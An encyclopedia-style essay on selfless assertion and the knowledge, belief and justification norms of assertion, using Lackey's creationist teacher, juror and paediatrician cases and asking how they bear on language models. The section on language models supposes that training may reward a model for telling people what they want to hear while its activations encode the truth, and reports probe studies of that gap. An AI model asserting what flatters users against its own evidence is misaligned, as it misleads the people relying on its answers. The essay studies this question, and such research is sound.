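# Selfless assertion, and language models that assert against their own internal evidence

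## Assertion, belief and the rules said to govern them

A selfless assertion is a statement that a speaker makes because the evidence supports it, although reasons unrelated to the evidence keep her from believing it. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey used cases of this kind, such as a creationist teacher who teaches evolution, to argue that a person can properly assert what she does not know. These cases also raise the questions of whether proper assertion requires belief and whether saying what one disbelieves is always lying. Both questions now arise for language models, because training can lead a model to give one answer while its internal workings carry information that points to another.

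### What an assertion is

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. Someone who says "There is beer in the fridge" normally asserts that there is. Someone who asks whether there is beer in the fridge, or wishes there were, has the same state of affairs in mind but asserts nothing. Philosophers call what is claimed, asked about or wished for the *content*, and what the speaker does with it the *force*. The logician Gottlob Frege saw that part of a sentence can have content without being asserted. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole conditional but only supposes that it is raining.

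Reciting also differs from asserting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, an actor says on stage that he is in the biology department. He is playing a man who asserts this, and nobody in the audience thinks the actor himself believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use the example of a pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet. She has to say what is printed but need not believe it.

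It is harder to say what the asserter adds. The usual answer is that she puts a claim forward as true. This works for most purposes, though someone who guesses or conjectures also does this in some sense. Many philosophers, following C. S. Peirce, add that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for it, so others may blame her if it is false or ask her to defend it. The actor and the pupil take on no such responsibility.

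### Knowledge, belief or good reasons

In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule governs assertion. It has the form "One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*", where *p* is any claim and *C* is some property. Most of the later debate is about what *C* is.

Williamson compared the rule to the rules of a game, but Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, points out that the comparison is loose. A chess player who attacks the king but leaves it a safe square has not checkmated at all. But on Williamson's own account, someone who asserts what she does not know, including a liar, still makes an assertion, though an improper one.

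Williamson proposes that *C* is knowledge, so one should assert only what one knows. His main evidence is remarks that sound wrong. For example, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" may well be true, but it is absurd to say. Under the knowledge norm, a speaker must know both halves of this sentence to assert it properly. To know the first half, she must know that it is raining. But she can know the second half only if it is true, which means she doesn't know that it is raining. Nobody can meet both conditions, so nobody can properly assert the sentence.

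A second argument comes from lotteries. However many tickets there are, it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly "Your ticket did not win" based on the odds alone, and the natural explanation is that the speaker does not know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds that hearers freely ask "How do you know?" even when the speaker never mentioned knowing anything.

The usual objection to the knowledge rule is that it demands too much. Suppose a woman looks at a café clock and says that it is 4:35. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped days ago, and most philosophers would deny that she knew. Or suppose a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Neither seems to have done anything wrong. Williamson replies that such speakers break the rule reasonably, and we excuse them. Critics, including Lackey, respond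 that if a reasonable belief is enough to excuse the speaker, perhaps the rule required only reasonable belief all along.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, propose a much weaker standard. Their rule is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question at hand, and they set a low bar for belief. Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. Asked what John will bring, he says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody minds. A host with 98 acceptances for a gala says that 98 guests will come, even though the chance that all 98 appear is only about 37% if each has an independent 1% chance of dropping out.

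Mandelkern and Dorst also look at how people prompt one another to make assertions. It is ordinary to ask "What do you think will happen in the race?" and to answer "Joe will win." A third person can then report that the speaker *thinks* Joe will win, but not, on that basis alone, that she is certain of it. "Are you sure?" is also a fair reply to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is a strange one. They explain that it is strange because the norm already required the speaker to believe what she said.

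They still need to explain what is wrong with "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". Their answer uses the example of a game show. A contestant admits that she does not know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells her to guess. She may then say "The war started in 1760", and she may also say that she does not know whether it started in 1760, but she may not say both in one sentence. Since each half is acceptable alone, they argue, her lack of knowledge cannot be what makes the combined sentence wrong. They suggest instead that a speaker must act as if certain throughout the assertion, but concede that they cannot explain why such a rule should exist. Some defenders of the knowledge norm reject this judgement about the game show and would expect the contestant to say "My guess is 1760".

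The simplest objection to a belief norm is that people believe things on a hunch, and a hunch seems a poor basis for an assertion. Requiring the belief to be true as well does not solve the problem. Maitra and Weatherson observe in *Assertion, Knowledge and Action* that most philosophers think a speaker who merely guessed right should not have made the assertion.

A third group defends the justification norm, on which one should assert only what one has adequate grounds to believe. Its best-known defenders are Igor Douven and Lackey, who calls her version the Reasonable to Believe Norm. The woman with the stopped clock and the man with the stolen cat both satisfy the justification norm, but the speaker with the hunch does not. Lackey's version also requires the speaker to assert the claim at least partly *because* it is reasonable to believe, though she need not believe it herself. Some philosophers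 find that omission unattractive and require both belief and good grounds. Defenders of the justification norm still have to explain why the lottery remark sounds wrong when the odds are so good, and what is defective about a false assertion made on excellent evidence.

The table sets out how the three norms judge the cases so far, along with the one that Lackey's examples add.

| Case | Knowledge norm | Belief norm | Justification norm |
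|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the time, by a stopped clock | improper | proper | proper |
| "I have a cat at home", after the burglary | improper | proper | proper |
| "Your ticket did not win", believed on the odds alone | improper | proper | proper |
| A hunch and nothing more | improper | proper | improper |
| Good evidence, no belief | improper | improper | proper |

The knowledge norm counts the assertion in the last row as improper because, on the usual view, knowledge requires belief. Mandelkern and Dorst's low bar for belief does not help make it proper either. They consider two people who give the same odds on a lottery ticket, one of whom thinks it will lose while the other suspends judgement. The first may say that it will lose, but it would be odd for the second to say so. On their view, belief matters in addition to the strength of the evidence.

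Experiments have tested some of these rows. John Turri (2013) told participants about Maria, whose inventory lists a 1990 Rolex that she does not own, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which favours a norm that requires truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel (2019) noticed that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that asking what she should say differs from asking what she may say. When they changed these details, most participants gave answers that favoured a norm requiring justification. Markus Kneer (2017) got similar results for false statements and for statements true by luck, and found that people reject assertions based on a hunch. The later studies shift the evidence towards justification over knowledge. But in none of the cases described here does a speaker have good evidence for a claim without believing it, so they cannot show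 whether a speaker needs belief as well as good grounds. Selfless assertions are important to the debate because they are cases of this kind.

### Proper in what way?

All three norms concern whether an assertion is proper *as an assertion*, but people judge what others say by many other standards. Someone who reveals a friend's secret may do wrong even though they know it is true. It is right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, although the lie normally breaks every norm in the table. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion* (a chapter with the same title as Lackey's article), says the question is how an assertion fares from a "purely cognitive or intellectual point of view", and notes that all sides accept breaking the norm when a life is at stake.

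Kindness, prudence and the law are easy enough to set aside in examples about murderers, but harder when the speaker has a job, such as a teacher with a duty to teach the syllabus or a doctor with a duty to inform patients. If a reader feels that such a speaker was right to say what she said, the reader may be responding to the quality of her assertion or only to the fact that she did her duty. Kvanvig warns that our intuitions usually concern whether an assertion was acceptable all things considered. A defender of the knowledge norm can therefore grant that a selfless speaker did well but deny that she asserted properly. Much of the dispute over Lackey's cases is about whether that reply draws a legitimate distinction or evades the objection.

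Greenberg argues in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* that asserting is an action and that ordinary norms on action already explain what is wrong with bad assertions, so no special rule is needed. If he is right, the two sides have no separate verdict on the assertion to dispute, and the remaining question is whether the speaker acted well given what she had to go on.

### Sincerity

A sincere assertion is one that the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. A flat-earther can therefore be sincere, while a swindler who means to lie is insincere even if what he says happens to be true. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, counted an insincere assertion as an abuse of the act, like a promise by someone who does not intend to keep it.

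Max Black and Donald Davidson held that anyone who asserts a claim represents herself as believing it, whether or not she does. This would explain why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds as bad as the version with "know". The speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies that she believes it. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences, and philosophers call the puzzle Moore's paradox.

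A sincere assertion can still be improper, as when someone asserts a groundless hunch that she believes. It can also lack candour. A double bluffer truthfully says what she believes in order to deceive a hearer she expects to take it for a lie. Philosophers disagree on whether saying what one disbelieves is enough for lying or whether a liar must also intend to deceive. A selfless speaker is insincere by the definition above, because she does not believe what she says, but "insincere" seems a harsh word for someone who sets her own conviction aside and passes on what the evidence supports.

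### Language models

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts a very large body of mostly human writing well. A pretrained model can continue a physics lecture or a conspiracy theorist's post equally fluently. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further, on chosen examples or with rewards for answers that people or other programs rate highly, so that it answers questions in a consistent manner. For example, in *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, Anthropic describes a document of principles that it uses in training and that directly shapes the behaviour of its model Claude, and warns that the model's outputs may not always live up to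 it.

A language model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers called *activations*. These can carry information about whether a claim is true, and researchers can often extract it with a simple classifier called a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that when developers reward a model for answers that people accept, they don't directly supervise its activations. The model's answers can then come to disagree with the information in its activations.

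Villuri and his co-authors give an example. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time. Yet a probe on its activations could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, even when tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data. Given a random conclusion of each kind, the probe would rank the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

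The rest of their analysis points more to a badly set cut-off than to a model concealing what it knew. Just before answering, the model gave YES and NO a score each, and the gap between the two scores already ranked the good conclusion higher about 89 times in 100. But the scores all favoured YES so strongly that the model always answered YES. One fixed correction to the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

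*Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several studies in which a model's activations tracked the truth while its text was wrong, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports the same for causal questions. These findings do not show that a model believes anything, because a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses. It is therefore safer to say that a model *encodes* an answer than that it holds one.

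The comparison with human speakers becomes pressing when training causes a model to give answers that contradict what its activations encode. Developers may reward a model for the answer that the evidence supports, although its activations still encode a common misconception from its pretraining text. Or they may unintentionally reward it for telling people what they want to hear, although its activations encode the truth. Is such a model like an honest speaker who defers to the evidence, a liar, or neither?

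## The creationist teacher: asserting what one disbelieves because the evidence supports it

Philosophers first discussed speakers who set aside their own convictions and defer to the evidence when they asked whether a teacher can pass on knowledge she lacks. Many have thought she cannot, just as someone in a bucket brigade cannot pass on water if his bucket is empty. Jennifer Lackey published a counterexample in 1999. As Graham and Bachman recount it in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (2019), a Catholic primary school requires its teachers to teach evolution and to keep their own views about it to themselves. One teacher, Mrs Smith, is a devout creationist, but she reads reliable sources, writes reliable lecture notes and teaches from them. Her pupils believe her and, it seems, come to know what she tells them, although she does not believe it and so does not know it.

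A creationist teacher who explains a theory and endorses it does more than relay a message. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel imagine a man called Rupert who has lost his voice and gets his eight-year-old son to ring the internet provider. The boy repeats instructions he doesn't understand, and Rupert fixes his connection. Defenders of the traditional view can say that the boy works like an answering machine and gives no testimony, but they can hardly say that about the teacher.

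Their usual reply is that somebody else knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* mentions the evolutionary biologists who wrote the books that the teacher read. Knowledge then passes from the biologists to the pupils through a teacher who lacks it. Peter Graham defended the traditional view against Lackey's case in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* (2006), but he had also devised a case that blocks this reply. A creationist teacher finds a fossil on a field trip, works out from the theory he teaches that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the children. If anyone is the first to know this, it is the children. Tyler Burge answers that different people along the chain hold different pieces of the knowledge.

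Carter and Nickel try to construct a case in which no one who passes on a claim knows it. A devout physicist detects a particle whose existence counts against one of his religious tenets. Two equally devout colleagues repeat the experiment and recommend the paper for publication, and a devout teacher presents the result to her class. None of the four believes it. If the class still comes to know that the particle exists, the students have gained knowledge that none of the four had. Lackey's explanation is that hearers learn from a speaker because her words are reliable, whatever she believes.

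Robert Audi raised a different difficulty. If a teacher would teach whatever the school required, pupils who rely on her word alone are merely lucky when it is true, so they do not gain knowledge from it. This is a fair objection to Mrs Smith, who teaches evolution because of a school rule. It is weaker against a teacher who chose the lesson because of the evidence, such as the one Lackey described when she turned from testimony to assertion.

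### Stella and the three conditions

Stella, the teacher in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), has had a deep Christian faith since early childhood, and it includes the belief that creationism is true and evolutionary theory false. She recognises that the scientific evidence against this belief is overwhelming, and she readily admits that she holds it on faith. She does not think she should impose her religion on other people, least of all on nine-year-olds, and she thinks a teacher's duty includes presenting what the available evidence best supports. So she tells her class, "Modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus."

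Lackey gives three conditions that such an assertion meets:

- **Non-belief:** the speaker does not believe the claim, for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence.
- **Evidence:** she is nonetheless aware that all the available evidence supports the claim very well.
- **Basing:** because of this, she asserts the claim without believing it.

Milić (2016), in *Against selfless assertions*, treats these conditions as a definition, while Gaszczyk (2019), in *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?*, treats them only as features the cases share. Either way, they exclude many speakers who say what they do not believe. A chemist who doubts a result because the data look thin but reports it anyway is not speaking selflessly, since her doubt is about the evidence. Norbert, a creationist biology teacher invented by Rachel McKinnon, is not speaking selflessly either. He thinks there is no evidence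 for evolution and teaches it only because his job demands it, whereas Stella would say the same things to the class because of the evidence.

A speaker with no view on whether the claim is true could meet the conditions, so Stella, who disbelieves what she says, is an extreme case. The conditions also do not require the claim to be true, though Tebben notes in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* that in all of Lackey's examples it is true or readers naturally take it to be.

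Lackey's other speakers include a paediatrician, whose grief has shaken his belief that vaccines are safe, and a juror called Martin. Martin grew up among racists and has only recently begun to see what is wrong with racism. He serves at the trial of a black man accused of raping a white woman. The prosecution's evidence is flimsy and the defence's is strong, but Martin cannot stop feeling that the man is guilty. He suspects that this feeling comes from the racism he still has, and concludes that he should tell others what the evidence supports. Outside the courthouse a childhood friend asks whether the man did it, and Martin says no.

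Martin regards the source of his non-belief as a fault in himself, whereas Stella values her faith. He also answers his friend in the street, where he no longer has a juror's duties. Both differences matter because several replies to Lackey work better for Stella than for him.

### The argument against the knowledge and belief norms

Lackey's argument against the knowledge norm has three premises and two steps:

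1. Stella's assertion that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* is proper.
2. Stella does not believe that they did.
3. Nobody knows a claim without believing it.
4. So Stella does not know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* (from 2 and 3).
5. So a speaker can properly assert what she does not know, and the knowledge norm is false (from 1 and 4).

The argument against the belief norm is shorter. If Stella's assertion is proper and she does not believe what she asserts, then proper assertion does not require belief, whether or not knowledge does. A philosopher who thinks people can know things without believing them could therefore defend the knowledge norm against this case, but not the belief norm.

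Premise 2 is part of the story, although participants in John Turri's experiments tended to say that such speakers believed what they asserted, even when told they didn't. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether Stella's assertion is proper and whether it is the assertion it seems to be.

Lackey holds that her speakers assert what they don't know "without being subject to criticism in any relevant sense". She needs a claim this strong because a speaker can break the knowledge norm and still be excused. Williamson had already discussed a bystander who shouts "That is your train" without knowing that it is. The bystander breaks the norm, but the hurry excuses him. Martin Montminy similarly says that Stella commits a minor offence against the norm of assertion to avoid a worse one against her professional duties. Milić replies that Montminy never shows the two cases to be alike. They do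 seem to differ in an important way, since the bystander is short of evidence and would check the departure board if he had time, while Stella has as much evidence as anyone could ask for and more time would not improve her position.

Kvanvig warns about verdicts that hold only all things considered, and a professional duty could produce such verdicts just as hurry could. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, answers with a case in which duty counts against the assertion. Jimmy has good evidence that there is no Santa Claus but can't fully believe it, perhaps because he is afraid of getting no presents. When his younger brother asks him, Jimmy says, "There is no Santa." He may have been unkind to spoil the story, but Willard-Kyle thinks he did nothing wrong *as an asserter*, just as a rude remark can still be fully candid. The case is evidence against the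 suggestion that moral approval produces the verdict, since there is little here to approve of. It won't persuade a reader who thinks Jimmy shouldn't have been so definite while he still half expected presents.

Turri argues from ordinary conversation that proper assertion requires belief. "Do you really believe that?" is always a fair challenge to an assertion. A speaker who answers that her beliefs are unimportant sounds evasive, and one who answers "No" seems to take the assertion back. The belief requirement would also explain why it is so odd to add "but I don't believe it" to an assertion.

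Tebben thinks the challenge is a request for evidence. Archibald tells his wife Beatrice that their unathletic son will win a place on the school baseball team, and she asks, "Do you really believe that?" He replies that the boy has practised all spring and has been lifting weights, which is a good answer even though it does not mention Archibald's beliefs. A bare "No" is harder to account for. Tebben thinks it sounds like a withdrawal of support because everyday speech does not separate what a person believes from what she is prepared to stand behind. A selfless speaker can avoid that impression by saying more. Stella could tell her pupils that people should base their beliefs on evidence and that her upbringing keeps her from taking her own advice. That would probably satisfy an adult, but it is less clear that it would satisfy a nine-year-old, and Gaszczyk suspects that young children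 would feel cheated on learning that their teacher does not believe the lesson.

### Two norms that do not require belief

Lackey's replacement for the knowledge norm, the Reasonable to Believe Norm, has two clauses. A speaker should assert that *p* only if:

1. it is reasonable for her to believe that *p*; and
2. if she asserted that *p*, she would assert it at least in part because it is reasonable for her to believe that *p*.

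The first clause requires only that it *would* be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, so Stella can satisfy it without believing anything about *Homo erectus*. The second clause rules out assertions by speakers who have good grounds but ignore them. Suppose someone asks you where Tom is, and to get rid of them you say "Tom's at the bar" because it's the first thing that comes into your head. Tom told you yesterday that he would be at the bar at seven, and you know it is now seven. It would be reasonable for you to believe what you said, but that played no part in your saying it.

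Willard-Kyle, who gives this example, doubts that the second clause belongs in the norm, because people can do the right thing for the wrong reason. He would say that you followed the rule about Tom by accident, and that others may still criticise you for paying it no attention. Stella satisfies both clauses, so the dispute doesn't affect her case, but it does affect what someone like Norbert has done wrong. A speaker who has good grounds but speaks only to keep his job breaks the norm on Lackey's wording, while on Willard-Kyle's approach he follows it but deserves no credit.

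Lackey's norm has more trouble with the flat remark "Your ticket did not win", which it permits. She therefore adds a separate rule against assertions that one can reasonably expect to mislead in the conversation. Willard-Kyle objects that this rule doesn't explain why the hearer assumes that the speaker has inside information, which is what makes the remark misleading. The hearer would seem to have no reason to assume this unless people normally expect speakers to be able to know what they assert.

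He makes this expectation explicit by proposing a norm that speakers should assert only what they are in a position to know. A person is in a position to know something if she could know it given her actual epistemic position. This is roughly knowledge without the requirement of belief. His example is a hypochondriac who cannot believe that he is free of flu. He has no symptoms, his tests are clear, his doctor says he is well, and he is in fact well. Someone with a different temperament could know this in his situation, so he is in a position to know it. The claim must be true, and the person must not need to investigate further, so someone who would have to look up the capital of Estonia is not in a position to know what it is.

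Like Lackey's norm, this one does not require speakers to believe what they assert, but it is otherwise as strict as Williamson's. Nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket lost, so nobody may assert it on that basis. The man whose cat the burglars took was not in a position to know that he had a cat at home, nor was the woman with the stopped clock in a position to know the time, so this norm forbids their assertions, though Lackey's allows them. Willard-Kyle also explains why a norm of assertion might ignore belief when a norm for believing could not. People assert things mostly for the benefit of others, and a hearer gets information of the same quality from a speaker who is in a position to know as from one who knows. This is close to the lesson that Lackey drew from Mrs Smith's pupils.

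Oddly, the norm's verdict is least certain for Stella herself. Willard-Kyle says in a note that he finds the doctor and the juror more convincing, because it is unclear whether Stella, given her other beliefs, is in a position to know that evolution happened. To decide whether someone is in a position to know a claim, one imagines her psychology changed but keeps fixed whatever gives her rational access to the world. Willard-Kyle leaves open what that includes. Stella is in a position to know if it includes only her evidence, but she may not be if it also includes the convictions through which she interprets that evidence. Martin, the juror, is an easier case because he already rejects the prejudice that stops him from believing.

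### Speaking for the school

Defenders of the knowledge norm who accept that Stella does not believe in evolution can still deny that she asserts it on her own behalf. When a copywriter writes "this toothpaste will freshen your breath" for a television advertisement, the toothpaste company makes the claim, and the copywriter only helps it to do so. Turri suggested in 2014 that Stella is likewise a mouthpiece through which her school, or science educators in general, assert that humans evolved. Scientists know this, so on this view her case is not a counterexample to the knowledge norm. Ernest Sosa draws a similar distinction between asserting in one's own person and asserting as the occupant of a role.

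Turri's full proposal is that Stella makes two assertions with one sentence, a proper one on behalf of the community and an improper one for herself. To show that the personal assertion is improper, he imagines her saying, "Speaking just for myself here, modern day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus." That would be improper, but Milić points out that she didn't say it. Turri still has to show that her plain sentence contains a personal assertion with that content.

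Lackey replies to the mouthpiece reading that Stella differs from an ordinary, knowledgeable speaker only in lacking belief, so anyone who denies that Stella asserts must hold that asserting requires belief. That would make it impossible to assert a lie. Tebben agrees with Lackey's conclusion but finds this argument unconvincing, because Stella also differs from many ordinary speakers in that she is speaking to a class as its teacher. He adds that Lackey weakens her case further by suggesting that Stella may think her faith-based beliefs fully rational. If Stella does think so, a plausible explanation for her telling children the opposite is that she is speaking for her employer.

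Tebben's solution is to change the story. Suppose Stella thinks that basing such beliefs on faith is a failing and desperately wishes she could believe in evolution, but her upbringing prevents her. This is coherent, just as a psychologist who studies implicit bias may recognise her own bias without being cured of it. Suppose also that Stella is at home with her own children, where she isn't speaking for a school, and tells them that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* because she wants to tell them the truth.

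His other example is Bruno, who is depressed and believes that his life will be one of frustration and sorrow. Bruno knows that this belief comes from his illness and not from weighing the evidence. He considers his loving family, stable job and other advantages and, in an earnest effort to tell his wife the truth, says that he has a happy and successful future ahead of him, even though he doesn't believe it.

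Bruno's case shows clearly that a selfless speaker doesn't need the backing of an institution, but it is a less secure counterexample to the knowledge norm than Stella's at home. A good job and a loving family are some evidence of a happy future, but they hardly establish one, and his depression is a reason to worry. He is also making a prediction, and Milić suggests in another context that a defender of the knowledge norm could treat predictions as a separate kind of speech act with a weaker rule. Stella's claim about evolution is well established and is not a prediction.

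Willard-Kyle reaches the same conclusion by taking away the role in stages. In the first case, Lackey's paediatrician is out for a walk when he overhears two parents wondering whether to vaccinate their child. He tells them that vaccines have no connection with autism and walks on. In the second, he isn't a doctor but has studied the evidence, and in the third, his community also has no doctors. The remark seems acceptable in all three cases. A defender of the mouthpiece reading could say that he takes on the role of public informant just by speaking up, but in that sense nearly everyone who asserts anything occupies a role, and the norm for assertions made in a role is the norm of assertion.

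The mouthpiece reading is therefore a reasonable account of Stella as Lackey originally described her, and perhaps fits Mrs Smith better. But it does not save the knowledge norm, because a single proper assertion without knowledge refutes it, and the woman talking to her children at home appears to make one.

### "According to the best available evidence"

Milić proposes that Stella does assert something for herself, but that it is weaker than her words suggest. She asserts that *according to the best available evidence*, modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She believes and knows this, so her assertion complies with the knowledge norm and is not selfless. Carter and Nickel describe an earlier version of the idea by Sebastian Kletzl, who compares Stella to someone lecturing on Plato's *Parmenides*. The lecturer sometimes says "Plato says that *p*" and sometimes just "*p*", but everyone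 understands that she is reporting the dialogue throughout.

Milić decides what a speaker has asserted by asking what she is obliged to defend. If someone challenges a teacher's lesson on evolution, he thinks, she need only show that the best evidence supports it. She could add that she personally prefers another account without sounding odd, and it would be out of place to press her further. To keep this reasoning from applying to every assertion, he uses another example of a stopped watch. If you say "It is six o'clock" and your watch has stopped, your assertion is improper. It would have been proper to assert only that it was six *according to your watch*, because that was true and you knew it. So in ordinary talk a speaker must defend the unhedged claim, and the classroom is an exception.

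Milić also offers a variant in which the content of Stella's claim stays the same but her speech act changes. She *presents* the claim instead of asserting it, which commits her to defending it only as what some source or theory holds. He remains neutral between the two accounts, though he develops the second in more detail.

Gaszczyk's main objection to the hedging account is that hearers couldn't tell when it applied. If a meteorologist who always bases what she says about the weather on data remarks that it is raining, her close friends may understand her to mean "according to the best available evidence, it is raining". A stranger who overhears her will think she said simply that it is raining. Asking what she is committed to defending doesn't settle which she asserted, because that is what the friends and the stranger would disagree about. Even if they agreed that she was hedging, they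 would still have to choose between "according to the best available evidence", "as far as I'm aware" and "in my opinion". A speaker who wants to hedge normally has to show it, since otherwise she misleads people about how much she is vouching for.

Gaszczyk also objects that Stella would not accept Milić's hedge, because she regards the evidence for evolution only as the best *scientific* evidence, not as the best available. This objection seems weaker. In Lackey's story, Stella's duty is to present what the available evidence best supports, and that includes evolution. The evidence condition, which Gaszczyk quotes, also requires the speaker to be aware of how well *all* the available evidence supports the claim.

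The juror case is a serious problem for Milić. Martin is not on duty when his friend asks him whether the man did it, and nothing in the setting implies an unspoken "according to the evidence presented in court". Milić accepts this, but replies that Martin is not a proper selfless asserter, because he is either lying or merely reporting that the court holds this view, which he believes it does. Milić has a point if the friend wanted Martin's private hunch. But people who ask whether an accused man did it usually want to know whether he did it, and Martin gave the answer he had best reason to think true.

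Tebben argues that Milić's own test counts against him. When Stella tells her children at home that humans evolved, they might protest, "But Mom, you don't even believe that!" To answer them, she can't just repeat that the evidence supports evolution, which they may well accept. She has to add that evidence is a better guide to the truth than faith on questions like this. In saying this she defends evolution itself rather than a claim about what the evidence suggests, so by Milić's test she asserted that humans evolved. Tebben doubts that the test favours Milić even in the classroom, because a teacher who cites evidence for a well-established finding is normally defending the finding.

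Tebben's argument works for a Stella who trusts the evidence over her own belief, but Lackey's original Stella might not be willing to tell her students that faith is the worse guide. If she thinks faith is perfectly good grounds for her own belief, the hedged reading fits her better than Tebben allows.

### Accepting without believing

Pascal Engel suggested in 2008 that the creationist teacher *accepts* evolution, although she does not believe in it. In the sense developed by L. Jonathan Cohen and Keith Lehrer, to accept a claim is to be willing to use it as a premise in one's reasoning and decisions. For Cohen, a person can adopt this policy whether or not she feels that the claim is true. A defence lawyer, for instance, might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, even if she does not believe it.

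Engel thinks that Stella accepts evolution because of her job, and Milić reports him as concluding that she only simulates an assertion, so the knowledge norm does not apply to her. Milić finds this strained, because a teacher giving a biology lesson doesn't look much like an actor simulating assertions on a stage. Tebben also objects that if Stella accepts evolution only because her job requires it, she is once again speaking for the school. He adds that if she is motivated by fear of losing her job, she probably doesn't accept evolution at all, since she can reason from the premise "If I don't act as though evolution is true, I will be fired" while treating evolution as nonsense.

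These objections apply only to acceptance for practical reasons. Stella could also accept evolution because of the evidence, and Tebben thinks this describes her well. She doesn't believe in evolution, but she accepts it and asserts what she accepts. On Lehrer's view, what a person accepts may even express her outlook more authentically than what she believes. Accepting something requires her to evaluate her beliefs and impressions, whereas a belief may persist from childhood without such evaluation.

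A defender of the knowledge norm could also appeal to acceptance. Lehrer holds that knowledge requires acceptance instead of belief, and Cohen holds the same about knowledge reached by inference, which presumably includes knowledge of human evolution. If either is right, premise 3 is false, and Stella knows what she asserts because she accepts a truth on excellent evidence. The norm then permits her assertion.

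### Knowledge as commitment

Tebben takes this route but replaces acceptance with commitment, which is a normative status rather than a psychological state like belief or acceptance. Someone who buys a shirt with a credit card commits herself to paying the bill, however she feels about it afterwards. Similarly, someone who commits herself to the truth of a claim must reason as though it is true whenever the question matters, and must not act as though it is false. To undertake such a commitment properly, she needs some indication that the claim is true, just as the shopper needs to meet the card issuer's conditions.

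His reason for thinking that knowledge requires commitment, but not belief or acceptance, comes from eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no psychological states. The theory may well be false, but he takes it to be an empirical hypothesis that could have been true. If it were true, scientists could discover this, and they would then know that there are no beliefs. So knowledge without belief is possible.

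Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires belief is likely to resist this argument. They can say that nobody would know anything in a world without beliefs, so scientists there might write down the truth about the mind without *knowing* it. Tebben assumes that successful science always yields knowledge, but they would dispute that in this case.

If Tebben is right, the next question is whether Stella is committed to the truth of evolution. He says she is, because asserting a claim is the standard way to commit oneself to it. She may therefore come to know the claim only in asserting it, which seems too late if the norm says that one must know something *before* one asserts it. So Tebben reads the norm as forbidding one to assert something while not knowing it. He argues that everyone needs this reading anyway. When a general tells a private on the battlefield "You are now Lieutenant Smith",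 he could not have known it beforehand, because it was not yet true. But he knows it as he says it, and he surely asserts it properly.

This can make commitment seem too easy to make. Tebben considers Leroy, who surveys all the evidence, concludes that a claim is false and asserts it anyway. Leroy has committed himself to the claim, but it seems wrong that such a careless act should meet a requirement for knowledge. Tebben answers that the same objection applies to belief. Brainwashing and drugs can produce beliefs, and nobody concludes that knowledge does not involve belief. Leroy doesn't know what he asserts because he has no justification for it, whereas Stella has plenty for what she asserts.

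That is a fair answer about Leroy, but the worry has another form. Philosophers who think that knowledge requires belief mean that the knower must herself take the claim to be true, in addition to having good evidence for it. If asserting a claim is enough to meet this requirement, then every speaker meets it for every claim she asserts. Tebben welcomes the result that selfless assertions can no longer cause trouble, because a speaker who asserts a true claim on good evidence that bears on it in the right way knows it. But the knowledge norm then requires only truth and good evidence, which is less than Williamson's rule originally required of the speaker, and it permits nearly the same assertions as the norm that Willard-Kyle offered as a rival to it.

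Commitment still restricts what Stella may do after the lesson. She must not reason as though evolution is false, but her creationism may well lead her to do so at church or in prayer. Tebben can say that she is then in breach of her commitment but still has it, just as a shopper who leaves her bill unpaid still owes the money. It follows that Stella could know that humans evolved and still think, on most days, as though they had not. Some readers will take this as a sign that Tebben's account of knowledge is wrong. Even readers who accept the account cannot use it to defend the belief norm, because that norm requires belief directly. Defenders of the norm have to say either that Stella's assertion was improper or that she believes what she asserted, whatever she tells herself.

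## The distraught doctor: does the speaker believe it after all?

Lackey's examples would not count against the belief norm if her speakers believed what they assert. It is hard to argue that Stella does, since she has thought evolution false since childhood. The argument is easier to make for Sebastian, the paediatrician, because he believed what he now says until recently.

Sebastian has researched childhood vaccines extensively and knows that all the scientific evidence shows no connection between them and autism. Then his eighteen-month-old daughter grows withdrawn shortly after a vaccination and is soon diagnosed with autism. He knows that the signs typically emerge around that age whether or not a child has been vaccinated, but grief and exhaustion lead him to abandon his earlier view. During a check-up, a baby's parents ask him about rumours of a link. He recognises that his doubt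 probably comes from the trauma, and that he owes his patients whatever is most likely to be true. So he replies, "There is no connection between vaccines and autism."

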